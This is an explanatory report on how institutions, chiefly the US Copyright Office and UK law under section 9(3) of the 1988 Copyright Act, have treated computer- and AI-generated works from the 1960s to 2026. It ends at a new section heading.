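# How institutions responded to machine-generated output, from the 1960s to 2026

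## What is machine-generated output, and which institutions had to judge it?

Machine-generated output is text, images, music, records, proofs or readings whose content a program produced. It is much older than chatbots and image generators. By 1965 the US Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers claims to creative works, had received applications for a musical composition, an abstract drawing and various compilations made by computers (*Annual Report of the Examining Division, Copyright Office*, 1965). Courts, scientific journals and standards bodies had to judge other kinds of output, such as printouts that lawyers offered as evidence, mathematical proofs too long to check by hand, papers written by a program, machine translations and computer readings of heart traces. These institutions had based their rules on the assumption that a person was responsible for the work, and they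 had to decide how to handle work without such a person.

### Three uses of a computer

Email is the simplest example of a computer only storing or sending words that a person wrote. The words remain the writer's, and a court can treat them much as it would treat a letter.

An author can also use a computer as a tool. An artist who edits an image in Photoshop uses the program to alter it but controls the result. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) therefore treats the artist as the author of the edited image, in line with a 1965 test based on whether a person or a machine had conceived and executed the work.

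In the remaining case, the program produces the content itself. The Copyright Office gives the example of a user who asks a text generator for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect a recognisable poem on that subject, in something like that style, but the program determines the rhymes, the structure and the words of each line. The Office compares the prompt, the instruction the user types, to a client's instructions to a commissioned artist, which identify what the client wants but leave the execution to the artist.

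Real objects often mix these cases. The same email has a header with addresses and times that no person typed. A spreadsheet may hold figures that a clerk entered beside totals that the program calculated. In its guide for prosecutors, *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual*, the US Department of Justice puts both in a mixed category and applies different rules to the human and mechanical parts. The Photoshop example is also less clear-cut now that the program includes AI features, because the Copyright Office examines edits made with those features as it would the poem.

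What counts as machine-generated also depends on who is defining it and why. The UK government, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), asked the public how criminal courts in England and Wales should treat such evidence. It proposed to cover what software generates, such as the output of accounting systems and automated fraud detectors, and to leave out what a device merely captures or records, such as breathalyser readouts, text messages and photographs. American prosecutors would class the very similar printout from a machine that tests blood for alcohol as the product of a computer process. This report counts a breathalyser reading as machine-generated output, even though the UK proposal would leave it out, because the device produces the number rather than a person.

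### What the four institutions control

Copyright authorities deal with who owns a work. Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to copy, adapt, distribute, perform and display the work, and ownership normally begins with the author. American law allows some legal fiction about who the author is. When an employee creates something as part of the job, the law counts the employer as the author, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics* explains. But the usual term of protection is the author's life plus seventy years, which assumes that the author is mortal.

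To qualify for copyright, a work must be original, which means its author created it independently, without copying, and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. The bar is very low, and examiners disregard artistic merit, novelty and labour, according to the chapter of their manual called *Copyrightable Authorship* (2021). But they do check whether a human being created the work, because copyright protects only expression created by a human. This rule is called the human authorship requirement, and it excludes a machine's poem however good the poem is.

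Registration is the entry of a copyright claim in an official record after an examiner has checked it. In the United States, copyright exists from the moment the author fixes the work in some lasting form, but the owner of an American work must have a registration, or a formal refusal, before suing for infringement. The examiner works mainly from the application and a copy of the work. The Copyright Office generally accepts the facts that an applicant states unless they are implausible or conflict with other information. It ordinarily makes no investigation of its own, and with roughly half a million applications a year it could hardly do so. As a result, an examiner often learns of a machine's part in a work only if the applicant mentions it.

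The rule against hearsay is one of the main rules courts use to decide what counts as evidence. Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside court and that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. For example, a letter in which a neighbour claims to have seen the defendant's car at the scene is hearsay if the prosecution uses it to show that the car was there. Courts exclude such statements unless an exception applies, largely because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made them.

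A telephone company's automatic log of calls fits this rule badly, because a person who dials a number is giving a system a command, not asserting anything. The Department of Justice therefore tells its prosecutors that such records are not hearsay. In England, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Records Evidence* makes a similar distinction. It separates information that a computer calculated, information that its programmers set it to record, and information that a person entered, and treats only the last as hearsay.

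Authentication is the other filter. The party offering an item of evidence must show the court that it is what they say it is, for instance that a printout came from a certain bank's records. The American threshold is low, requiring only enough evidence to support that finding. The opponent may then challenge the item, and the judge or jury decides how much weight it deserves. A record can pass both filters and still be wrong, since faulty software can produce a genuine printout of a false figure. Under a presumption of reliability, English courts assume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not.

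Scientific journals control what enters the scientific record, mainly through peer review, in which other specialists check a submitted paper before a journal or conference accepts it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, calls peer review an important extension of the scientific process but concedes that its actual value is widely debated. A journal need not send every manuscript to reviewers, and their advice does not bind the editor, who may reject a paper even after accepting it if doubts arise about its integrity. Authority over the scientific record is therefore spread across a great many editors, each of whom makes the final decisions for one journal, rather than held by a single body like the US Copyright Office.

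Standards bodies set requirements for products and processes. The glossary entry *standard* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a technical standard as a document that a recognised body approves, by consensus, for common and repeated use. The US Department of Commerce's *Trade Guide* to the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade contrasts standards, which are voluntary, with technical regulations, which governments make mandatory. The two are linked, because the agreement requires governments to base their regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Checking whether a product meets a standard is a separate task, called conformity assessment. A laboratory may test the product, a certifier may vouch for it, or the supplier may declare that it complies.

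A standard can address the finished product or how people make it. A requirement that a translation be accurate applies equally to a human translator and a program, but a program alone cannot meet a requirement that a qualified person revise every sentence.

### Five kinds of response

Faced with machine output, institutions have tended to do one of five things, or several at once.

The easiest way to handle machine-generated output is to fit it into an existing category, which avoids the need for a new rule. American courts already had an exception to the hearsay rule for business records, meaning records that an organisation makes and keeps in the ordinary course of its work. Many courts admitted computer records under that exception without first asking whether the records were hearsay. *Electronic Fingerprints*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, criticises most courts for largely ignoring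 the difference between records that a computer stores and records that it generates. When courts use an existing category, they also keep asking the questions designed for it. A bank manager can truthfully testify that the bank routinely keeps certain records without knowing how the program calculated the figures in them.

An institution can also refuse the output. The Copyright Office will not register material if a machine produced what it calls the traditional elements of authorship, such as literary or musical expression. A refusal works only if someone recognises the output as machine-generated. The Office's 1965 report predicted that some applications would not reflect the true authorship and that examiners would register works they would have rejected had they known the facts.

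A special rule applies only to machine output. In England and Wales, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer-produced documents out of evidence unless the party relying on them showed, among other things, that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the contents. Such a rule can directly address the risk that worries people, but it must define what it covers, and that definition can become outdated. Parliament later repealed section 69, and the UK government has pointed out that the same wording, if reinstated today, could cover text messages, email chains and social media posts.

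Under a disclosure rule, an institution allows machine help if the user declares it. Since March 2023, applicants registering a work with the Copyright Office have had to disclose any AI-generated content and briefly explain what the human author contributed. This puts the burden on applicants, who know how the work was made. The rule relies on their honesty, although knowingly making a false statement about a material fact in an application is a crime.

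Finally, an institution can leave each decision to individual judges, examiners or editors. Copyright examiners decide case by case, and registering one work does not bind the Copyright Office to register a similar one. Discretion suits a technology that changes faster than institutions can revise their manuals, but applicants cannot rely on an earlier success to predict the next decision.

Institutions can easily combine these responses, as the Office did with three of them in its 2023 guidance. It refuses purely machine-made material, requires applicants to disclose such material when it forms part of a larger work, and leaves examiners to judge whether the human share is enough. After receiving more than 10,000 public comments, the Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that existing law could settle these questions without new legislation.

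### Speed and quality

Speed is the easier part of a response to judge. The response lag is the time from an institution's first known encounter with a kind of machine output to either its first written position or its first binding rule. These two end points can be years apart, so a lag is meaningful only if its end point is specified. The starting point can also be uncertain. In 1965, the Copyright Office mentioned that it had received an application for computer-composed music "in past years", but gave no date. Its remarks on the subject were a written position but not a binding rule, because they appeared in an annual report to the Librarian of Congress.

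How well an institution responded depends on more than speed: whether its rule prevented the intended harm, whether people followed it, how much of a burden it imposed, and whether the institution had to reverse it. For a criminal court, the main harm is a wrongful conviction; for a journal, a false result in the literature; and for a copyright office, an exclusive right over something that no person created. The burden falls on honest users as well as on the institution. If prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer had worked, the burden would extend well beyond complex frauds. Computer evidence is also used in high-volume prosecutions, such as those for driving offences. The UK government raised this concern when it asked for a solution that would be practical to operate.

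These measures can conflict, because a rule can be easy to apply and widely followed but still fail badly at its purpose. The English presumption that computer evidence is reliable spared courts a technical inquiry in routine cases. But the government now says its limits were starkly shown when hundreds of sub-postmasters were wrongfully convicted on false evidence from the Post Office's Horizon accounting software.

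Compliance is especially hard to observe. The Copyright Office knows that some applicants failed to disclose AI-generated material, because they named the AI tool in the work's title or acknowledgements. An applicant who failed to disclose it but left no such trace would look just like one who had used no AI, so any count of known violations is a minimum.

Reversals also need careful interpretation. An institution may drop a rule because it was a mistake from the start, or because the technology around it changed. A rule can also survive for a long time because nobody reviews it. The presumption of reliability took effect in 2000, but the UK government did not ask the public whether it was fit for purpose until January 2025.

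## How did the US Copyright Office treat the first computer-made works?

Histories of copyright and computer-made works tend to begin with "Push Button Bertha", a love song to the computer that composed its melody. *Adventure Tomorrow*, a science programme on Los Angeles television, broadcast the song in July 1956. The engineers Martin Klein and Douglas Bolitho had programmed the computer, a room-sized Datatron 205 that cost $135,000, to compose popular tunes. According to Guerrieri's *Automation Divine*, they studied the year's hundred top songs and drew three rules from them, such as that after five rising notes the sixth must fall. They added three older rules of melody, then fed the machine random digits that each stood for a note. The program kept the notes that satisfied all six rules and discarded the rest. The songwriter Jack Owens wrote the words.

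### A refusal without a record

Later writers say that the Copyright Office refused to register the song. Bridy, a law professor, reports in *The Evolution of Authorship* (2016) that the Office's stated reason was that nobody had ever tried to register music written by a machine. Bridy cites Klein's 1957 magazine article for the song's origins but cites no record for the refusal. Zvi Rosen, a law professor who studies the history of copyright, describes the song as "apparently rejected" in Mostly IP History's *What Does John Cage Have to Do with AI Authorship?* (2024) and notes that no official source confirms the rejection.

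The nearest thing to an official source is the remark in the U.S. Copyright Office's 1965 report about an application, made before that year, to register computer-composed music. The Office did not give the work's title or the outcome. The work may have been "Bertha", but there were other candidates. Students at Harvard had programmed a computer to write hymn tunes, and in August 1956 musicians premiered parts of a string quartet that a University of Illinois computer had composed. The records therefore do not establish that the application was for "Bertha" or that the Office rejected it.

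Even if the refusal happened as Bridy describes, it would be a weak precedent. Being the first of its kind is not a legal ground for rejecting an application, and Bridy points out that the Office had no statute to cite. The story also leaves out Owens, whose lyrics were ordinary human writing.

The gap in the record also makes it uncertain how long the Office took to respond. If someone applied for "Bertha" soon after the broadcast, the Office took about nine years to reach its first written position, in 1965. Counting from the first applications with a firm date, which arrived in the year to June 1965, it took less than a year. The Office's response to computer programs is easier to date. As Rosen recounts in Mostly IP History's *Fifty-Five Years of Software Copyright* (2019), the first known attempt to register a program came in 1961, and in May 1964 the Office announced that it would accept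 them. It doubted whether a program was an author's writing, but its policy was to resolve doubts in the applicant's favour where it could.

### Noll's three letters

A. Michael Noll has given a much fuller account of his own copyright application, for the picture *Gaussian-Quadratic*. He wrote this recollection in November 2025, some sixty years after the events, and he quotes none of the letters. The German art centre ZKM published it on its page about the picture.

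Noll worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where in 1962 he began programming an IBM mainframe to draw patterns. For "Gaussian-Quadratic", the program took each point's horizontal position from calculated random numbers and its vertical position from a quadratic equation. When a point was too high for the plotter, the arithmetic wrapped it back round. Noll had not planned this, but he thought it made the picture look more like Cubist art. The program could generate many versions, and he picked the ones he liked.

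The Howard Wise Gallery showed the picture in April 1965, and a Bell Labs lawyer then suggested registering it. Noll wrote to the Copyright Office, describing the picture as computer art. The Office replied that it registered only works by humans, not by computers or machines. Noll answered that a program combining mathematics with randomness had created the picture, and the Office said it could not register randomness. He then explained that a program had also calculated the "randomness", so the numbers only looked random to people. The Office accepted the work. Noll believes it was perhaps the first piece of digital computer art on the register.

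Noll changed his explanation during this exchange but not the picture. The explanation that succeeded was odd, because whether numbers are truly random or only look random has little bearing on who created a picture. He could have made the better arguments that he had chosen the equations and preferred this version to others, but he does not recall telling the Office so. If his memory is right, an applicant's wording could decide whether the Office recognized an author.

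### The typewriter comparison

The first reply Noll remembers was also stricter than the Office's published position. The 1965 report lists an abstract drawing alongside the computer-made compilations. The drawing may well have been Noll's, since the dates fit, but the Examining Division, which checks applications, did not name the artist.

The Division wrote that it could not refuse a work just because someone had used a computer in making it. Typing a manuscript on a typewriter, which is also a machine, does not make it uncopyrightable. The Division said the crucial question was whether the computer was merely the instrument of a human author or whether the work was "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine".

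Abraham Kaminstein, the Register of Copyrights and head of the Office, listed computer authorship among its three major problems that year. He reworded the same question in his own annual report, and later lawyers quote his version. He asked whether a work was "basically" one of human authorship, which leaves room for some contribution from the machine. He also asked who had conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship", among which he counted selection and arrangement as well as literary, artistic and musical expression. That addition was important for compilations, because the authorship in a directory lies mostly in what the compiler includes and how the compiler orders it, and a computer that sorts and selects could take over that part.

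Neither version includes guidance for examiners on works that a person conceives and a machine executes. Noll's picture and "Bertha" were arguably both such works. The two reports also give no example of a computer-made work that had passed or failed.

Examiners had little time to work out the answer for themselves. Between 1956 and 1965 annual registrations rose about 30 per cent, from 225,000 to 294,000, while the Division's budgeted posts rose only about 8 per cent, from 58 to 63. The Division calculated that each examiner was doing the equivalent of an extra day's work a week, and it warned that the strain was beginning to affect the quality of the work. Examiners could write to applicants, and the Division sent nearly 43,000 pieces of correspondence that year. But they had no reason to write about a drawing or a parts list if the applicant had not mentioned a computer, and the Division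 expected many applicants to hide a machine's part in this way.

### How the Office handled chance music

Examiners had more practice with a related problem that did not involve computers. Some composers set up a process but let something or someone else determine what the audience heard. From the early 1950s, John Cage used chance procedures, including the ancient Chinese divination system *I Ching*, to choose the notes of his pieces. Other composers left much of the music to the performers.

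The Office explained its approach in a January 1968 letter to the publisher Composer/Performer Edition, which had applied to register a set of four works by the composer Robert Ashley. For a work to count as music, the composer had to have made most of the choices of pitch, rhythm and so on, and to have kept some control over whatever remained open. A work did not qualify if chance methods had produced all or a substantial part of it. The Office thought that one of the four works, *Crazy Horse*, could qualify. But the score of another, *Esteban Gomez*, was a circle of dots that only suggested what to do, and the fixed authorship was in the accompanying text. The Office therefore offered to register *Crazy Horse* as music and the other three as text, in the class it used for books, or to register the whole set as text.

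Cage's silent piece, *4′33″*, was registered in the same class. Rosen found that the Office received a copy in 1965 but received the application to register it as text only in 1968. He infers that the publisher first tried to register it as music and failed. Dorothy Keziah, who headed the Office's music section, explained in a 1970 article that musical copyright protects sounds, and that these scores did not fix any sounds that came from the composer's own creative thought. She added that borderline cases should be registered as music, and a good number of Cage's other works were.

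The Office refused, however, to register the Armstrong Cork Company's Montina flooring, on the grounds that it lacked authorship and its design was not fixed. By the end of 1964 the company was suing the Register of Copyrights. Rosen, who has published the case file, counts the case among the early disputes over works of indeterminate form.

These decisions went further than the 1965 reports. They roughly indicated how much a person had to decide, and they let applicants who fell short register the text of their instructions instead. But a text registration protected much less than a musical one. It covered the wording of the instructions, and the Office reminded Ashley's publisher that copyright does not extend to the ideas, plans or methods a text describes. Another composer could describe the same method in different words and use it to produce similar sounds.

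### From an open question to a settled assumption

In 1973 the Office put the human authorship requirement into the first edition of its practice manual, the *Compendium*. According to Bridy, the manual excluded works that did not "owe their origin to a human agent". Eight years after Kaminstein had posed his question, the manual still contained no guidance on how examiners should recognise such works.

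The following year, Congress set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) to study copyright and new technology. Kaminstein had allowed that a machine might one day conceive and execute a work, but CONTU's *Final Report*, published in 1978, concluded that there was no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer "in any way contributes authorship". It called the computer an inert instrument, like a camera or a typewriter, that could do only what people directed it to do. In 1965 the typewriter had served as an example of how using a machine does not disqualify a work, but CONTU used it to describe all computers.

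This left the question of which person was the author. CONTU's "obvious answer" was whoever employs the computer. It reasoned that the programmer was no more the author of the output than a novelist is the author of a translation of the novel. But it also said that copyright depends on "at least minimal human creative effort at the time the work is produced". These two statements can conflict, and CONTU did not discuss cases where they do. For example, someone who merely started the Datatron's song program would have employed the computer but made no creative effort, while Klein and Bolitho had done all their creative work beforehand.

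CONTU consulted the composer Milton Babbitt, the computer artist Kenneth Knowlton and the computer scientists Joseph Weizenbaum and John McCarthy. McCarthy, who directed Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, wrote in February 1978 that machines able to create works independently were too speculative to consider at that time. CONTU recommended no change in the law, but it asked Congress and the Copyright Office to keep watching the subject, and the Office to report back if legislation seemed necessary.

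A footnote in the report suggests that examiners were less sure than the commissioners that computers contributed nothing to the works made with them. When someone submitted music composed with a computer, the Office's performing arts section asked for specific information about its authorship. It registered the piece only if the applicant had exercised enough control over its production to count as its author. This test resembles the one for chance music, and it would have been pointless if computers never contributed anything, because every applicant would have passed.

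*Compendium II* (1984), the second edition of the U.S. Copyright Office's manual, required a literary work to contain a minimum of expression "owing its origin to the author". In one example, the Office would register a translation from Russian into French but not a Cyrillic text respelled in the Roman alphabet, because the respelling was "merely a mechanical act". The result was the same whether a clerk or a program did the respelling, since neither had any choices to make. The example doesn't cover a program like the Datatron's, which produced something new each time it ran.

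Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, challenged CONTU's view. According to Bridy, it argued that programs had become too sophisticated and interactive to be compared with cameras and typewriters, and suggested that the computer might sometimes be a co-creator. As Bridy reads the report, the agency acknowledged that such works would be copyrightable if people had made them, but left open what to do when computers had. Britain gave computer-generated works a legal author by statute in 1988, but the American rule did not change. Under the 2014 draft of the *Compendium*'s third edition, which Boing Boing (2014) quoted at length, the Copyright Office would refuse registration if it "determines that a human being did not create the work". The draft's first examples were a photograph taken by a monkey and a mural painted by an elephant.

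### Did the Office solve the problem early?

In a draft article, "AI Authorship: A Case of History Repeating Itself?", Rosen argues that the Office gave answers in the 1950s and 1960s that still apply to AI-generated works, according to Acast's *Zvi Rosen on the History of Copyright in Computer-Generated Works*. His "The Future Was Then", published in the *Indiana Law Review* in 2026, treats generative AI as one more form of mediated authorship, in which something stands between the creator and the finished work and materially shapes it. As Buteau sets out the argument in *AI authorship has been here before*, cameras, player-piano rolls, chance music and early computer art all raised the question of which parts of a work came from a person. The Office answered that machine output alone is not enough for copyright, but that a person's selection, arrangement or editing can be.

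Rosen uses the Cage files to argue that the Office could register an AI prompt as text even when it refuses the output, because someone who writes a prompt resembles a composer who writes instructions for a chance piece. The parallel is a good one, but the applicant would again own only the words of the prompt. Anyone could still copy the image or story, which is presumably what the applicant cares about.

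The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) told an appeals court that it had "consistently" read the Copyright Act as requiring human authorship. It was defending its refusal to register a picture that Stephen Thaler had attributed to a machine. The Office quoted Kaminstein's question again in its 2025 report on AI, in a passage that the blogger Boucher criticises as more "it depends" rule-making.

But the rule may also have lasted because it was seldom needed. *Emergent Works* (Boyden, 2016) remarks that the problem of computer-generated works fascinated legal scholars but "has never seemed very pressing". Bridy's *Coding Creativity* says much the same about policymakers. The surviving evidence fits this view. The 1965 report mentions one musical composition, one drawing and an unstated number of compilations, in a year with 294,000 registrations. As late as 2016 Bridy could find virtually no case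 law directly on whether an author must be human, because hardly anyone had had enough money at stake to make a court decide.

The small number of known cases is hard to interpret because examiners relied on what applicants told them. Noll ran into trouble only because his letter mentioned computer art. Carlisle likewise argues in *Who owns machine / AI created music?* that Thaler's picture would probably have been registered if he had not named a machine as its author. The Office's files therefore cannot show whether few people submitted computer-made works or many did without mentioning the computer.

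The objection does not refute Rosen's historical claim, because the Office did recognise the problem early and worked out a usable test on real applications for chance music. But the objection does make the rule's sixty-year survival weak evidence that it worked, since for most of that time the Office knew of few cases and had no reliable way of detecting the rest. The Office's position has also changed more than its court brief implies. In 1978 CONTU said that its view of the computer as an inert instrument matched the Office's practice. By 2023 the Office was refusing to register machine-made text on the ground that the program, not the user, had determined the words. The Office still asked Kaminstein's question, but it could no longer assume, as CONTU had, that the answer would always be a human author.

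## Why did Britain give computer-generated works a legal author, and did it work?

A committee under the judge Sir John Whitford reviewed British copyright law in the 1970s. Its report, *Copyright and designs law* (1977), treated the computer as a tool, as CONTU did in the United States a year later. On this view, the author of a computer's output could only be whoever had devised the instructions and supplied the data. Yet in 1988 Parliament made a rule that gave a legal author to works with no human author.

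### How the government changed its mind

The tool theory had held up well in court. In the 1980s the *Daily Express* ran a prize competition in which readers checked the letters on a card against grids printed in the paper. A programmer had produced the grids with a computer. Other newspapers copied them and argued that they had no copyright because a computer had made them. Whitford himself heard the case, *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post* (1985), and rejected the argument. He thought it as unrealistic as calling a pen the author of what someone writes with it.

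At first the government also saw no need for a special rule. *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* (Goold, 2021) describes the government's white paper of April 1986, which set out plans for legislation. The white paper identified three possible authors: the person who wrote the program, the person who supplied the data and the person who ran the computer. It found that the lack of a rule for choosing between them had caused no practical problems. Courts could ask who had provided the essential skill and labour, and if nobody had, there would be no copyright.

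Eighteen months later the government introduced a bill that became the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which did contain a special rule. Lobbying probably explains much of the change. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025), a study based on archival research, finds that lobbyists feared the existing 1956 law gave too little protection to output over which no person had direct control. They asked for a separate right like the one that protects sound recordings and films, which need no creative author.

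Lord Young, the trade secretary, called the bill the first copyright legislation in the world to deal specifically with artificial intelligence, and said it would let people invest in AI systems with confidence. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the rule on computer-generated works was also meant for more ordinary things, such as statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a problem. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, Kenneth Clarke, who presented the bill to the Commons, said that as far as he knew it was free of party controversy. Parliament passed the Act in November 1988, more than eleven years after Whitford's report.

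### What the Act provides

Section 178 defines a computer-generated work as one generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author. An early draft used "a computer", but the Lords agreed to remove the "a" because, as Lord Young explained in Hansard (1988), the number of computers should not matter. The change suits modern AI services, which typically run on many machines at once.

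Under section 9(3), whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" counts as the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work. The Act uses almost the same words to identify the producer of a film or sound recording, who may organise and pay for the work without creating any of it. The author of a computer-generated work can therefore be a company.

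This legal author has weaker rights than a human author. Copyright in a computer-generated work lasts fifty years from the end of the year it was made, while a human author's copyright now lasts for life plus seventy years. The legal author can stop others copying the work and can sell or license it, but lacks a human author's moral rights to be named and to object to damaging changes to the work.

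Section 9(3) keeps the ordinary requirement that a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work be original. The lobbyists had wanted a right like the film producer's, which has no such requirement. Parliament adopted the producer's test for ownership but put it among the rules for works that need an author's originality.

### One image, three possible authors

Suppose someone asks an online service for a watercolour of a harbour at dawn. One company runs the service, using an image model that another company developed. The first question is whether the user is a human author in the ordinary sense. A user who controls enough of the picture's expression, or substantially repaints it afterwards, may own a normal copyright, and section 9(3) then doesn't apply. If the user made the image in 2026 and died in 2066, that copyright would last until the end of 2136, compared with the end of 2076 if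 the image were a computer-generated work.

If an image has no human author, the user, the developer and the operator can each say that they made the arrangements necessary to create it. The user chose the subject and caused this particular image to exist. The developer built and trained the model, which took most of the money and skill. The operator provided the computers and may have added instructions or filters that affected the result. The Act doesn't specify whether the author is the person closest to the image or the one who invested most. The comparison with film producers arguably favours the companies.

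The UK Government thinks the author will usually be the person who typed the prompt. This reading is sensible, but no court has confirmed it for generative AI. Contracts can avoid some disputes by settling whether the user or the company owns a copyright, and OpenAI told the government that it claims no copyright in what its systems generate. However, a contract cannot create a copyright that the Act does not grant.

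### The pool game case

The main decision on section 9(3) came in a lawsuit over an arcade pool game. Its maker, Nova Productions, sued rival makers, including Mazooma Games, for copying it. Part of the claim concerned the pictures on the screen, which the program assembled from stored images as the player lined up and took shots. The High Court had to consider who authored each frame.

In 2006 Mr Justice Kitchin held that the designer of Nova's game was the author of its frames, because he had devised the look of the game's elements, set the rules for generating each frame and written the program. The player had contributed no artistic skill or labour and had made none of the arrangements necessary to create the frames. Nova still lost, because its rivals had taken only general ideas, and it lost again on appeal in 2007.

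The case is also an uncertain guide to the harbour picture. A player of the pool game moves objects the designer drew, under rules the designer set, whereas a person writing a prompt may ask for something the model's developer never imagined. The user's claim to authorship is therefore stronger than the player's, though perhaps not stronger than the developer's.

Writing in 2021, Goold could find no other case that had interpreted the section. People may still have relied on the rule, since a clear rule can keep disputes out of court, and Britain has no copyright register in which to count claims. But courts needed the rule less than the lobbyists expected, because each finding of ordinary human authorship leaves section 9(3) with less to cover. According to *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act*, judges have been willing to find such authorship in highly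 automated output, as Whitford did with the newspaper grids.

### Originality without an author

In 1988 a British work was original if enough skill, labour and judgment of the right kind had gone into it. In the *Infopaq* case of 2009, the European Court of Justice held instead that a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, and Britain has kept this test since leaving the European Union. Later decisions explained that a work meets the test if it results from free and creative choices that give it the author's personal touch.

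A work with no human author seems unable to meet the originality requirement. Goold argues that section 9(3) conflicted with that requirement from the start, because the older test of skill and judgment also depended on human qualities. If a person supplies the originality, that person is an ordinary author and section 9(3) is unnecessary. If nobody does, the work is not original and gets no copyright.

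Section 9(3) could be read as an exception to the originality requirement, so that a computer-generated work qualifies as long as it isn't copied from something else. Films and sound recordings already qualify on this basis, even a recording of birdsong. Goold rejects this reading because the section plainly refers to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, which the Act requires to be original. Goold also cites the 1986 white paper as evidence that Parliament meant to keep the requirement, but this evidence is weak because the white paper opposed any special rule.

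The UK Government accepts that the section appears contradictory but doubts that a court would treat it as meaningless, since Parliament clearly intended it to have an effect. The Government is probably right, but nobody can say which machine-made works would qualify until a judge decides what "original" means for such works.

### Similar laws abroad

A few other countries have similar rules, though British lawyers sometimes describe Britain's as unique, as the law firm RPC does in *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. Goold cites provisions in New Zealand's Copyright Act of 1994 and Ireland's of 2000. The government's 2026 report lists India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore as having similar protection, which it describes as largely untested in their courts too. Singapore is a doubtful example, because its Court of Appeal held in 2011 that such works need a human author. The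 government's list omits Ireland, perhaps because the report discusses the European Union as a whole, and EU law has no such rule.

The United States requires a human author and has no equivalent to the British rule. China has no equivalent either, although some Chinese courts have protected AI-generated images under ordinary copyright law.

### Two consultations with opposite defaults

*UKIPO's public consultation on AI and IP* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2022) reports that in 2021 and 2022 the Intellectual Property Office asked whether the rule struck the right balance between rewarding investment and encouraging creativity. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government announced that it would leave the rule unchanged. Its reasons, as the MP Mims Davies summarised them on her website, were that there was no evidence the protection did harm and that AI was still at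 an early stage.

A second consultation ran from December 2024 to February 2025, mostly about whether AI companies could train their models on copyright works. This time the government said it would prefer to remove the rule unless respondents provided enough evidence of its benefits. It received 11,520 responses, but fewer than half addressed computer-generated works. Of those who did so in the online survey, 78 per cent opposed keeping the current protection. On a related question, 87 per cent said the law needed to be clearer.

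Most responses came from the creative industries and other copyright owners, and many repeated or built on template letters, so these percentages do not measure public opinion. The answers are also hard to reconcile. Only 34 per cent of respondents said how removal would affect their own organisation, but 41 per cent of those expected a negative effect. Their most common written comment was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better.

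The lack of evidence that anyone used the rule is more informative, because the government had asked for such evidence directly and people with a financial interest had good reason to supply it. Some respondents said they did not use the protection, and few AI companies discussed it in detail. In March 2026 the government reported minimal evidence that the rule was used or had any material effect on creativity and innovation. It proposed to keep monitoring the rule and to remove it if no evidence of its value emerged. Works that people make with AI assistance would keep their copyright, and so would AI-generated films and sound recordings.

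The government found little evidence about the rule's effects in either 2022 or 2026. It kept the rule in 2022 because nobody had shown that it was harmful, then proposed removing it in 2026 for lack of evidence that it was useful.

The proposal has not become law, so section 9(3) remains in force. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) described removal as likely but deferred. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department and gave the AI minister a seat at cabinet (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026). By October the chair of the Commons culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, was asking which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), covers deepfakes, labelling, licensing and creators' control of their work, but not computer-generated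 works. The new government has given no public sign of whether or when it will repeal section 9(3).

### Certainty, investment and repeal

Supporters of the rule value it mainly for certainty. The law firm Proskauer calls it imperfect but says it gives a starting point for deciding who owns AI output. A business that wants to license a machine-made illustration needs an owner who can grant the licence. *Submission* (2025), an academic response to the second consultation, favours extending the rule to cover generative AI directly, arguing that such AI is more than a tool but not fully creative. Other respondents suggested keeping the right but shortening it, generally to between two and ten years.

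At present, a business can't be sure whether its illustration qualifies or which of several parties owns it. This uncertainty weakens the argument for keeping the rule because it provides certainty. Repeal would make clear that anyone could copy images with no human author. It would leave open how much a user must contribute to count as an author, as the current law does.

The investment argument is much weaker now than it was in the 1980s. Producing such works could be difficult and expensive then, so a right to stop copying might have helped investors recover their costs. An AI service can now make another image for very little. The government also points out that the United States and China attract more AI investment without a special rule, but this is weak evidence because both countries attract investors for many other reasons. OpenAI's statement that repeal would not affect the company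 is stronger evidence.

Many creators supported repeal because they hoped it would reduce competition from machines, but it might not. AI output would become less valuable to own but free to reuse, and free pictures could compete even more strongly with illustrators' work. Goold considers the possibility that unprotected works will undercut human ones but doesn't regard it as a reason for copyright. He argues that the public doesn't need a legal monopoly if the market supplies plenty of creative work without one. That is persuasive on the usual economic view of copyright, but it does little for illustrators who are losing commissions.

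The case for repeal is stronger. The rule has no demonstrated benefit, and ordinary copyright already covers works to which people make a real creative contribution.

### What Parliament gained by acting early

Legislating early did little visible harm. No known court judgment has depended on section 9(3), and the rule required no paperwork. Acting early also meant that Britain already had a law on who authored computer-generated works when image generators arrived.

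But the lawmakers of 1988 had to guess what they were regulating. In the 1990s, a separate database right from the EU came to protect some of the output they had in mind, such as compilations of weather data. They did not foresee services that let millions of people generate pictures cheaply, with the work divided between users, operators and developers, and they could not know that the test for originality would change. Because so few disputes reached court, judges had no chance to adapt the rule to these changes, and in 2026 its meaning was still largely a matter of opinion.

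## What did copyright authorities decide once anyone could generate text and images?

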